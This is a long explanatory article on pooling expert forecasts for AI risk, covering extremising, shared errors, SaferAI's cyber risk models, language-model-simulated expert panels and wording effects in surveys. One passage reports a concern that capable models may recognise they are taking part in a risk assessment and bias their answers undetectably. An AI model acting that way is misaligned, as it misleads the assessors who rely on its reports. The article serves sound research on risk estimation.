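Extremising means moving a pooled probability further from a starting point, usually 50%. It is useful when experts have different evidence. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 50%, and two experts each have an independent piece of evidence that is three times as likely if the event will happen than if it won't. Each expert says 75%, so any average of their answers is also 75%. But together the two pieces of evidence multiply the odds by nine, so the right answer is 90%. Each expert was right to be cautious about evidence they hadn't seen, but the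 average is too cautious because the group has seen all of it.

A common method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. In the example, the right power is 2, because 3² = 9. If both experts had relied on the same piece of evidence, the right answer would be 75% and the right power would be 1. The right power therefore depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps, and analysts usually estimate this power from past forecasts. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) mentions a model by Satopää and colleagues that combines forecasts on the log-odds scale and performed well on geopolitical questions, where many outcomes were available.

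For rare events, the result of extremising depends heavily on the starting point. Extremising the pooled estimate of 1.7% away from 50% with a power of 2 gives 0.03%. But if the experts started from a base rate of 0.1%, their evidence had raised the probability, and extremising should raise it further, to 23% with the same power. Nobody has outcomes from which to estimate the power for AI catastrophes, and the participants in the extinction project would not agree on a base rate, so their extremised estimates would mostly reflect the analyst's own assumptions.

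### What calibrated forecasts can reveal together

Recent theoretical work shows how much information an average can miss. Guo and colleagues give the example of two calibrated weather forecasters:

| Days | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Actual frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Middle third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Last third | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Forecaster 2 gives a 2/3 chance of rain only in the first third of the days, so calibration requires rain on two-thirds of those days. Forecaster 1 gives a 1/3 chance throughout the first two thirds, so it must rain on one-third of the days in that period. The rain in the first third already accounts for all of these, so it never rains in the middle third, even though both forecasters give a 1/3 chance there and any ordinary average of their forecasts would also be 1/3.

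Calibration usually leaves several possibilities open. In those cases, Guo and colleagues calculate which decision gives the best guaranteed result across all of them. If the forecasters are exactly calibrated, this decision is never worse than relying on the best single forecaster.

Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, aim to build a forecaster that is calibrated and at least as informative as a chosen expert. Their example has three equally common types of patient. One doctor gives types 1 and 2 a 30% chance of illness and type 3 a 70% chance. Another gives type 1 a 10% chance and types 2 and 3 a 60% chance. If both doctors are calibrated, the chance is 10% for type 1 and 70% for type 3, and it must be 50% for type 2 because types 1 and 2 average 30%. The combined forecaster can therefore give 10%, 50% and 70%, which is more informative than either doctor's forecasts.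 Tang and Zhang prove that a computer can find such a forecaster efficiently if the forecaster may give randomised answers for the same type of case. If it must always give the same answer, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for all cases.

These results require calibrated forecasters whose answers the analyst can compare over many cases, such as days or patients. A panel on AI catastrophe gives each answer only once, so the results don't provide a better rule for pooling its estimates. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) studies a more similar situation, in which the analyst sees only the experts' probabilities and doesn't know what they believed before seeing their evidence. It looks for rules that limit how badly the pooled forecast can perform in the worst case, which is a more modest goal than calibration.

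### Errors that experts share

Averaging experts' estimates reduces errors only to the extent that the errors differ between experts. By the formula in the previous section, if any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.4, even the average of a thousand experts' estimates would typically be 63% as far off as a single expert's estimate.

The effect on calibration depends on how the analyst pools. The table assumes a very large panel of equally good experts, with normal errors and individual 90% intervals that have a hit rate of 50%:

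| Correlation between experts' errors | Hit rate of linear pool | Hit rate of quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Nearly 100% | 87% |
| 0.4 | 98% | 71% |
| 0.6 | 89% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 55% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

When the correlation is low, the experts disagree a lot and the linear pool is too wide. As the correlation rises, they agree more and the pool narrows, even though its error grows. At a correlation of 1, pooling achieves nothing. The linear pool is about calibrated near a correlation of 0.6, but only because the disagreement there happens to match the experts' overprecision.

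Cooke measured how much real experts' errors have in common, using 40 panels with 698 experts. The quantiles at which the true values fell in the experts' distributions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. For experts as overprecise as those in the table, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.46 between their errors. At that correlation, the hit rate would be 96% for the linear pool and 68% for the quantile average. Experts' hits and misses on their 90% intervals were much less correlated, so they shared errors about the centre more than errors about the width. Agreement within a panel did not predict its accuracy.

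Experts on AI risk may share more errors than these panels did, since they read the same research and follow the same AI systems. In the 2022 tournament, both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, so any average of the two groups' forecasts would have underestimated it too.

An analyst who suspects a shared error has to allow for it separately. In the example of the two experts with means of 0 and 4, the linear pool has a variance of 5. If the analyst thinks both could be wrong in the same direction, by an amount with a standard deviation of 2, the variance should rise to 9. Asking more experts with the same background would not reduce the added variance of 4.

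## How do elicited distributions become an estimate of AI risk, and can language models supply them?

The yearly harm from AI-assisted ransomware depends on many uncertain quantities, such as how many criminal groups attempt it and how often they succeed. A risk model combines distributions for these quantities into one distribution of harm. The spread experts give each quantity affects the expected harm as well as the interval around it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the nonprofit SaferAI, describes how to build such a model, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine, and a language model simulated experts for the other eight. Language models have so far been better at matching experts'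 best guesses than at judging uncertainty.

### From a scenario to its factors

Each risk model covers one kind of attacker, target and attack. SaferAI's example lists of these allow 560 combinations, so the researchers kept nine that were mostly common, realistic and likely to change with AI. They range from hobbyists' phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. The expected yearly harm in each is

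number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

Separating the first two factors distinguishes AI that draws in new criminals from AI that lets existing ones work faster. The risk model breaks the probability of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining access to a network and moving through it. Experts estimate the chance that each necessary tactic succeeds if the one before it has, and the model multiplies their estimates. If six tactics each have an 80% chance of success, the overall chance is 26%. At 90% each, it is 53%, so small errors in the same direction can double the estimated harm.

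The researchers first set a baseline for every factor from historical data and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert then reviews it. The data are poor because attackers seldom reveal their failures and companies often keep quiet about being attacked. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, SaferAI changed three of the twelve probabilities in one risk model and rewrote the reasons to match. The reviewer, who knew that some values might be false, objected to all three. But for one step, the reviewer suggested 60%, between SaferAI's original 50% and the false 85%, so the false value may still have influenced the reviewer.

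### Asking how AI changes each factor

Nobody can yet observe how a given AI system changes these factors, so the method uses benchmark tasks as an indicator of capability. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks. Cybench is the set of contest tasks used in SaferAI's earlier malware pilot, and BountyBench tests whether AI can find, exploit or repair 40 real software flaws. The researchers matched each factor to one benchmark and chose five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, experts then estimated the factor, assuming that task was the hardest one the AI could solve more than nine times out of ten.

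The experts' answers map benchmark performance to risk, so an analyst can estimate the risk from a new AI system using its benchmark score, without asking the experts again. This works only if the benchmark is relevant, and often it isn't. For example, neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although several of the attacks begin with deception. AI systems also don't all solve tasks in the same order, so "the hardest task it can solve" may be a poor description of what a real system can do.

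The procedure is demanding for experts. The risk model for ransomware against small firms has ten factors, so covering five tasks requires 50 estimates. For each estimate, experts answer the four-step question and give their reasons, in two rounds under the IDEA protocol. To save time, the researchers skip any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

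### From answers to a distribution of harm

The next step is to fit a curve to each answer. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars, they use a version called the PERT distribution, with the mean

(a + 4m + b)/6,

where a is the lowest possible value, b the highest and m the most likely. If the damage from an attack is most likely $400,000 and can range from $100,000 to $1.9 million, the mean is (0.1 + 1.6 + 1.9)/6, or $0.6 million. The limits a and b are not the expert's own bounds. A computer searches for the limits that make the curve agree with the expert's range and confidence.

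This fit treats the expert's best guess as the most likely value, on the grounds that people tend to report this value when asked for a best guess. If an expert meant $400,000 as an average, the fitted curve's average would be 50% higher. The curve also gives no probability to damage above b. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that the method probably underestimates risks where rare, extreme losses make up much of the harm, and recommends modelling those separately.

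A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the curves. In each run, the computer randomly picks one expert, randomly draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. The results of many runs form a distribution of yearly harm, which amounts to an equally weighted linear pool of the experts' distributions for that harm.

An invented example shows how the spread grows. An expert estimates four independent factors, each with a 90% interval that runs from half the median to twice the median. The distributions are lognormal instead of beta or PERT to keep the arithmetic simple.

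| | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 10–40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 25–100 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 2.5–10% |
| Damage per success | $400,000 | $200,000–800,000 |
| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | $5–80 million |

Multiplying the four lower bounds gives $1.25 million, and multiplying the four upper bounds gives $320 million. The interval for the total is narrower than that range because the four factors are unlikely to all be near their lower bounds or all near their upper bounds. The mean is about $29 million, well above the median, because the distribution stretches further above the median than below it.

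Suppose the expert is as overprecise as people often are, with 90% intervals that contain the truth only half the time. By the calculation in the first section, each interval should be about 2.4 times as wide on the logarithmic scale. With that correction, the 90% interval for yearly harm runs from about $0.7 million to $590 million, and the mean rises to about $165 million, although all four medians stay the same. In a model that multiplies factors, overprecision therefore makes the risk look smaller as well as more certain.

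### Why each run uses one expert

Drawing every factor in a run from the same expert preserves the relationships between that expert's answers. Suppose one expert thinks AI changes none of the four factors, and so expects no increase in harm, while another thinks it doubles each of them, and so expects a sixteenfold increase. If each run uses one expert, half the runs give 1 and half give 16, with an average of 8.5. If the computer instead picked an expert afresh for each factor, the average would be 5.1, and the most common result would be a fourfold increase, which neither expert expects. Mixing the experts would also combine one expert's estimate for a late step in an attack with another's idea of how the attack began.

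This solves only part of the problem, because the simulation still treats each expert's own errors as independent. An expert who underestimates how useful AI is to criminals will probably underestimate several factors at once. If the four errors in the example were perfectly correlated, the 90% interval would be $1.25 million to $320 million, and the mean would rise from $29 million to $83 million. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, think independence is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at hiding it. But estimating the correlations takes a lot of work, because five factors have ten pairs that could be correlated and ten factors have 45.

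Experts state how unsure they are about the average value of each factor, so the simulation shows uncertainty about expected yearly harm but leaves out variation from one year to the next. A 5% chance that expected harm exceeds $80 million is easy to misread as a 5% chance that next year's harm will exceed that amount.

### What the nine experts' answers looked like

The human experts estimated AI's effect on ransomware attacks against small firms. Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges on questions where their best guess was further from the group's average. They should, because disagreeing with well-informed colleagues is a reason for doubt. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so the width of some experts' ranges was almost unrelated to how unusual their best guesses were.

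This measure compares spread with disagreement, so it can't show whether anyone was right. An expert with better information than the others could reasonably give a narrow range far from the average. The measure also uses the raw distance between the lowest and highest values, although experts could attach a different confidence level to each range. If the calculation pooled factors on different scales, it would overstate how good the experts' judgement was. A factor in dollars has larger ranges and larger distances from the average than a probability, so range and distance would correlate even without good judgement.

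Experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit. Since the risk model multiplies all the factors, disagreement about the quantities directly affects the total.

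Two answers suggest that some experts didn't use all the information they were given. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks. Either answer could be a considered opinion, since an expert may distrust the baseline or think that something other than AI limits the attackers. It could also be a slip, which is easy to make in a list of 50 estimates. An analyst can't tell which it is without asking the expert.

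In the final distribution, the mean was higher than the 75% quantile, so more than three-quarters of the simulated values were below the expected harm that a summary would normally report. If the distribution were lognormal, its 90% interval would have to extend at least a factor of nine either side of the median. The expected harm then depends mostly on the upper tail, where the experts have the least evidence.

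### Many narrow questions or one direct question

The argument for asking experts about each factor, instead of asking directly for a distribution of total harm, is that people find narrow questions easier to think about and are more likely to interpret them in the same way. The answers also show where the risk comes from, so defenders know which step to protect and researchers know which uncertainty to reduce. The textbook *Uncertain Judgements* cites three studies from 1988 to 1996 as evidence that breaking up a question improves estimates, but none of them concerned AI.

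The main argument for the direct question is that experts can account for things the risk model leaves out. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them. If losses grow, companies will improve their defences and governments may step in. A model that multiplies four fixed factors ignores these responses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* accepts a version of this argument. An expert may have a good sense of how often skilled attackers get into a network without being able to list every route, and any list will miss some. Experts who estimate small steps may also each imagine a different attack, so their combined figures may not describe any attack that could really happen.

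Agreement on narrow questions can also be misleading. Suppose two experts give similar answers for all four factors, but one thinks the total will be $20 million and the other $500 million. At least one of them must reject the way the risk model combines the factors. If the analyst reports only the calculated total, that figure hides the experts' disagreement and reflects the analyst's own choice of model structure.

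How accurate the calculated total is depends on whether errors in the factors cancel out. Using the earlier example, with calibrated intervals that extend a factor of two either side of the median, the total has these 90% intervals:

| Correlation between errors in the four factors | Interval for the total, either side of the median |
|---|---|
| 0 | Factor of 4 |
| 0.5 | Factor of 9 |
| 1 | Factor of 16 |

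If experts who answer directly are usually within a factor of five, asking narrow questions gives a better estimate when the errors in the answers are independent and a worse one when their correlation is 0.5. For AI risk, we know neither the typical error of direct answers nor the correlation. An analyst could measure both on quantities that can be checked. For example, the FBI's yearly figure for ransomware losses equals the number of complaints times the average reported loss. One randomly chosen group of experts could forecast the total, and another could forecast the two parts.

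Participants in the workshop doubted that the available data justify very detailed risk models, which may give a false sense of accuracy. They expected the field to need several risk models, built on different assumptions. For instance, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes networks of linked variables to judge when AI makes a cyber threat intolerable. If two models give different estimates of harm but rank the possible defences in the same order, they can still inform a choice between defences, but not a decision about whether the total risk is acceptable. The nine SaferAI risk models cover only part of the possible attacks, so even perfect answers would not give a total for cyber risk.

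Narrow questions are therefore hard to replace when choosing defences. Asking the experts to estimate the total risk directly as well takes little extra effort, because they are already taking part. A large gap between that estimate and the total calculated from their narrow answers would show that the risk model omits something the experts consider important, or that the experts hadn't thought through what their answers imply.

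### Language models in place of experts

Nine risk models need thousands of estimates, far more than a few busy experts can supply, so Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, answer as five invented cybersecurity specialists. It received the baseline and a benchmark task, worked out what an AI able to solve the task could do, and gave an estimate with an interval. A second round didn't noticeably improve the estimates, so the researchers used only one round. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

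Both the human and the simulated experts completed the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. When the probabilities and quantities were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

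The close match on probabilities is weaker evidence of agreement because the humans and the language model had seen the same baseline. Suppose the baseline for a step is 50%, the humans estimate 60% with AI, and the language model estimates 57%. The language model's probability is only 5% lower than the humans', but its estimate of the uplift is 30% lower (7 points instead of 10). Comparing the changes from the baseline would be a stricter test.

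The simulated experts differed less from one another than the human experts did, perhaps only because one language model played all five. The spread of each simulated expert's distribution also matched that expert's distance from the group less consistently. The human experts' distribution for the total had a longer tail for more capable AI, which makes sense because nobody has seen such systems in use. The tail of the simulated experts' distribution did not lengthen in this way, and it was shortest for the best AI of the time.

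In several of the other risk models, the language model gave intervals much narrower and more symmetric than the baseline intervals it had been shown. In two of the nine risk models, large-company ransomware and state espionage, the estimated risk was lower with the best AI of late 2025 than with no AI. The language model's explanation was that unreliable AI tools might get in the attackers' way, but Murray and colleagues think the narrow intervals also contributed.

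Under the PERT formula, a lower upper limit can reduce the expected damage even when the best guess rises. In the earlier example, damage had a most likely value of $400,000, limits of $100,000 and $1.9 million, and a mean of $600,000. Suppose a simulated expert thinks AI will make attacks slightly more damaging and raises the most likely value to $420,000, but the limits of the fitted curve are now $200,000 and $640,000. The mean, in millions of dollars, becomes (0.2 + 4 × 0.42 + 0.64)/6 = 0.42, or $420,000. The best guess has risen by 5%, but the expected damage has fallen by 30%, entirely because the upper limit is lower. An analyst can catch this by checking whether the expected value and the best guess move in the same direction.

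### Tests of simulated panels

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) examined simulated panels more thoroughly. One language model plays five characters who follow the Delphi method, and another instance of the same model, the facilitator, summarises their answers. The true values of most risk factors are unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on cybersecurity benchmark scores, which they could check. They removed one AI system's score from a table of results and had a panel estimate it from the remaining scores and a description of each system.

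For the two strongest language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98 on three benchmarks. Their average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for always guessing the average of the other scores. The estimates became almost useless when the researchers hid the names of the benchmarks and the AI systems, so the panels were using knowledge about the systems rather than only patterns in the numbers. The accuracy doesn't seem to come from memory of published results, because the models' errors were about three to four times as large when they had to recall Cybench scores without seeing the table.

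This test covers the central estimates. The panels' stated ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz asked the panels for plausible ranges without setting a confidence level, so there is no exact target for how often the ranges should contain the true score, but ranges that miss it more than half the time are too narrow to be plausible. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as calibrated intervals. The task was also easier than estimating risk, because the missing score usually lay among known scores for similar systems, while there is no comparable record of the harm that similar AI systems have caused.

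Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In the malware pilot, GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of one human group by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates, 12.8 points away from the same group. In SaferAI's ransomware study, the panels stayed close to the humans on probabilities but not on quantities. These are the final medians for AI that can solve the hardest task, with their products added:

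| | Baseline | GPT-5.1 | Human experts | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 27 | 30 | 175 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 310 | 400 | 900 |
| Total attempts | 2,000 | 8,370 | 12,000 | 157,500 |

Replacing one language model with the other changes the total by a factor of 19. Both gave similar reasons, such as limits on criminal groups' capacity and pressure from the police, so a reader could not have told from the reasons how far apart the models' numbers were. In the third study, on how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level, both models gave about half the human median for 2050 under strong warming. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

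One disagreement between the human experts and the simulated panels came from a misread question. The ransomware study's briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. When asked to estimate the average payment with AI, the human experts started from $550,000, but four of the five characters in each simulated panel started from 30% of that amount, or $165,000. After the researchers reworded the question, all the characters started within 6% of $550,000. The misread figure is 70% below the intended one, which matches the largest gap that Murray and colleagues found with a different language model. The same ambiguity may have caused part of their gap, though the match could be a coincidence.

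The second round made the mistake worse. One character played by Claude Opus 4.1 had read the question correctly and answered $575,000. After seeing that the others' answers were much lower, it called itself an outlier and moved to $275,000. An analyst who looked only at the final round would have seen a panel converging and missed that its one correct member had moved toward the majority's mistake.

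More generally, the summary reduced the average difference between characters played by the same language model from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5. The difference between language models fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4. Five characters played by one model are therefore much closer to one expert than to five, and their agreement after discussion is a poor guide to how uncertain the answer is. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from the disagreement between language models.

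Simulated panels are useful mainly because they are cheap to repeat. Rerunning the three human studies with simulated panels cost about $180 in total. An analyst can reword a question or add or remove evidence, then see how the answers change. When Lorenz and Fritz added ice measurements made after the original study, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. Analysts could also use simulated panels to find ambiguous questions before human experts spend weeks answering them.

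### How wording changes a language model's answers

Language models should respond to evidence, but they also respond to how it is presented. Jhang (2026) tested this in *Hearsay or Fact?* on everyday judgements in 15 setups, covering language models from several companies. In a typical case, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest it has rained, and news of a water festival nearby makes rain less likely. The language model gave a probability before and after the new information, which began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

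On average, the probabilities moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 percentage points when the information was presented as fact. In 13 of the 15 setups, they moved 2 to 9 points less when the information was presented as something someone had said. Giving hearsay less weight is reasonable, but that alone would only make the movements smaller. In many setups, the hearsay wording also made probabilities move in the wrong direction more often.

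Jhang also compared asking for a single probability with asking for five possible probabilities, each with a weight, which together form a small distribution. In every setup, asking for five reduced the share of answers at or near 0% and 100%, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. The spread of the five also depended on the wording. In Google's Gemma 31B, for instance, it narrowed by 13.3% after a stated fact and widened by 7.6% after a reported one.

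The experiments used small everyday scenes, and their data show only which way a probability should move, so they can't establish how large the change or how wide the spread should be. But they give analysts a reason to test the wording of their briefings. A simulated expert could give a different median and interval after reading "criminal groups now use AI to write malware" than after reading "a security company says that criminal groups now use AI to write malware". If a small change of wording moves the estimate as much as a real change in the evidence, the interval should be at least wide enough to cover the estimates from both wordings.

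### What agreement with human experts proves

Most of the support for simulated experts on AI risk comes from their agreement with human experts, whose answers nobody has been able to check. The human groups in the malware pilot disagreed with each other, so a language model's estimates were almost bound to be closer to one group's. GPT-5.1 matched the group with the higher estimates, while SaferAI found that its simulated experts resembled the more conservative humans. Both results count as agreement with experts, but they support different levels of risk.

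Language models also learn from text that experts write and read, so they may repeat experts' mistakes. If experts are as likely to be right as wrong about a question, and a language model gives their answer 90% of the time when they are right and 80% of the time when they are wrong, its agreement should raise one's confidence in the experts only from 50% to 53%. A simulated panel that matched the virologists' forecasts for the laboratory trial described earlier would have been just as wrong as they were.

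Jackson and colleagues also warn that the method is circular, because the language models supplying the estimates are the same kind of system as those being assessed. More capable models may recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment, and their answers could be biased in ways that are hard to detect. Officials may also be less willing to accept a language model's judgement than an equally accurate human one. The workshop paper suggests combining human and simulated experts, with the humans overseeing and correcting the simulated ones.

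It also suggests checks that don't require known outcomes, such as whether the most important factors stay the same when different people supply the estimates. A risk model that fails such a check is unreliable, but one that passes could still be wrong about the amount of harm. Predictions recorded in advance would provide stronger evidence, and SaferAI hopes to record them for experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. One of its risk models also predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise enough for security companies to notice. But attackers' methods and AI systems are both changing quickly, so it would be hard to tell whether AI had caused such a rise.

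Controlled experiments avoid that difficulty. Before the results are known, human experts and several language models could each give 90% intervals for the success rates with and without AI. With enough such questions, analysts could compare how often the experts' and the models' intervals contain the measured rates. They would then learn whether simulated experts are calibrated, as well as whether they agree with people.

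## How does the wording of a question about a rare catastrophe change the answer?

Human experts' estimates depend on wording too, and the effect can be enormous when the event is very unlikely. In one survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, and one in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing some examples. Surveys of AI experts also differ in what counts as a catastrophe, what counts as caused by AI, and what respondents are asked to assume, so their results can be far apart even if the experts' beliefs are similar.

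### Why small probabilities are hard to state

On a percentage slider one metre long, every probability below 1% falls within a centimetre of zero. One in a thousand is a millimetre from zero, and one in a million is a thousandth of a millimetre. Someone who thinks the probability is one in a million but answers in whole percentages has to choose between 0%, which means impossible, and 1%, which is 10,000 times their estimate.

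These differences matter in a risk model. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance to 8,000. But people have little intuition for the difference, because nobody sees enough cases to notice that one kind of event is a thousand times rarer than another. Scoring rules hardly help, because if the real chance is one in a million, a forecaster who says one in a thousand has an expected Brier score only 0.000001 worse than someone who gives the right answer.

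Some people state tiny probabilities. In the 2022 existential risk tournament, seven participants put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. Among the rest, the lowest twentieth of answers were about one in a million or less, and the highest twentieth were 37% or more.

### Percentages or odds

Alongside that tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Williams, who co-wrote one of the institute's posts on the tournament, says they came largely from Britain and the United States. The survey asked for the chance of extinction as a percentage. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

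| Public's median estimate, by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

When members of the public answered in percentages, their median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI was between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. The public's median was more than 100,000 times lower than the superforecasters' when people answered in odds.

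The follow-up switched from percentages to odds and also added examples, so it can't show which change made the difference. The examples of rare events could have lowered the answers, but both medians were below the chance of a newborn becoming president, so people weren't just picking a value from the middle of the examples. People may also choose very large round numbers when answering in odds, since "one in a million" is an everyday phrase for something that hardly ever happens. Separating the two causes would take four groups, with percentages and odds each tested with and without the examples.

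It is unclear which answers are closer to what people believed. Many respondents may have meant only that extinction is very unlikely, which they could express as 5% on a percentage scale or as one in several million on a scale of odds. If people have no number in mind, their answer depends largely on the response format.

The experiment didn't include experts or superforecasters. Most of the tournament's experts had already formed considered views on these risks, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, so both groups would probably change their answers less. But if the format changed experts' estimates by even a factor of 600, a thousandth of the factor for the public, their median for AI extinction would fall from 3% to 0.005%.

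### Years or probabilities

To forecast when an event will happen, an analyst can ask people for the year by which it reaches a given probability, or for its probability by a given year. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, randomly assigned respondents to one of these questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Half gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

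One milestone was when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers who named years for fixed probabilities gave this a 50% chance within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years reached 50% only at 34 years. An earlier survey found a similar difference. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that timelines were 57% shorter when the question fixed the probabilities. It also reports that no demographic characteristic significantly predicted timeline length after accounting for question format.

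A tendency to spread probability evenly across the periods doesn't explain this gap. The fixed years divide the future into four periods: the first ten years, the next ten, the following thirty and everything later. An even split would put half the probability within 20 years, so this tendency should have made the 34-year answer earlier. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, and give both equal weight. AI researchers have tended to underestimate progress, so the shorter timelines may be closer to the truth, but this reasoning applies to AI milestones and not to catastrophes.

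The choice of wording has a large effect on estimates of near-term risk. If an event has the same chance of happening each year, a median of 17 years implies an 18% chance within five years, and a median of 34 years implies 10%. For many catastrophes, though, an analyst has to fix the year and ask for the probability, because someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will ever cause human extinction can't name a year by which the chance reaches 10%.

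### Tasks or occupations

The same survey found an even larger gap between two descriptions of nearly the same milestone. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for the 1,714 researchers asked about machines that could do every *task*, but not until 2116 for the 774 asked about machines that could do every *occupation*. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

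Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Before the question on all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would replace workers, although both questions were only about what would be feasible.

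### Twenty-four risks and five levels of harm

In a survey led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries for probability distributions on 24 AI risks. Of these experts, 214 completed all three Delphi rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

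For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, which the guidance described for ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–1 million |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1–100 million |
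| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The average probabilities of catastrophic harm by 2030 included:

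| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, all 24 still had at least 5%. If 18 risks of 10% each were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the results this way, because catastrophes are likely to be correlated and the survey had no question about the combined chance. The categories also overlap. For example, AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both of the first two rows.

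A worried minority can raise such averages a lot. If three-quarters of a panel said 5% and the rest said 70%, the average would be about 21%, but the median would be 5%. On the project's website, MIT's *Severity & Concern* describes its chart as showing the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is the average probability the experts gave to a catastrophe, but a reader could conclude that about a fifth of them expect one.

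### Could five levels have raised the top one?

As an earlier section explained, people's probabilities tend to drift towards an even split, which here would put 20% on catastrophic harm. Suppose the experts' answers were a weighted average of their beliefs (80%) and an even split (20%), the same weights as in the earlier ransomware example. The beliefs behind their answers would then be:

| Probability stated | Underlying belief |
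|---|---|
| 21.5% | 21.9% |
| 12% | 10% |
| 7% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 1.3% |

The highest figures barely change because they are already close to 20%, but the lowest are much less reliable. An expert who thought catastrophic harm impossible would still state 4%, so the finding that every risk has at least a 5% chance could come largely from the format.

The results for one risk, the mistreatment of AI systems that might be sentient, support this suspicion. None of the survey's ten kinds of harm covered harm to AI, so the instructions told experts to adapt the column on human rights. Several commented that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a judgement of the risk. Yet this risk, too, was given at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm. Experts who didn't know how to apply the scale may well have spread their points across it.

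Other evidence suggests that the pull towards an even split was limited. The levels had detailed descriptions, which Saeri and colleagues tested on six experts beforehand. The averages differed between risks and fell by up to 10 points when experts assumed mitigations, so the experts were responding to the questions. But a partial pull would reduce these differences without removing them.

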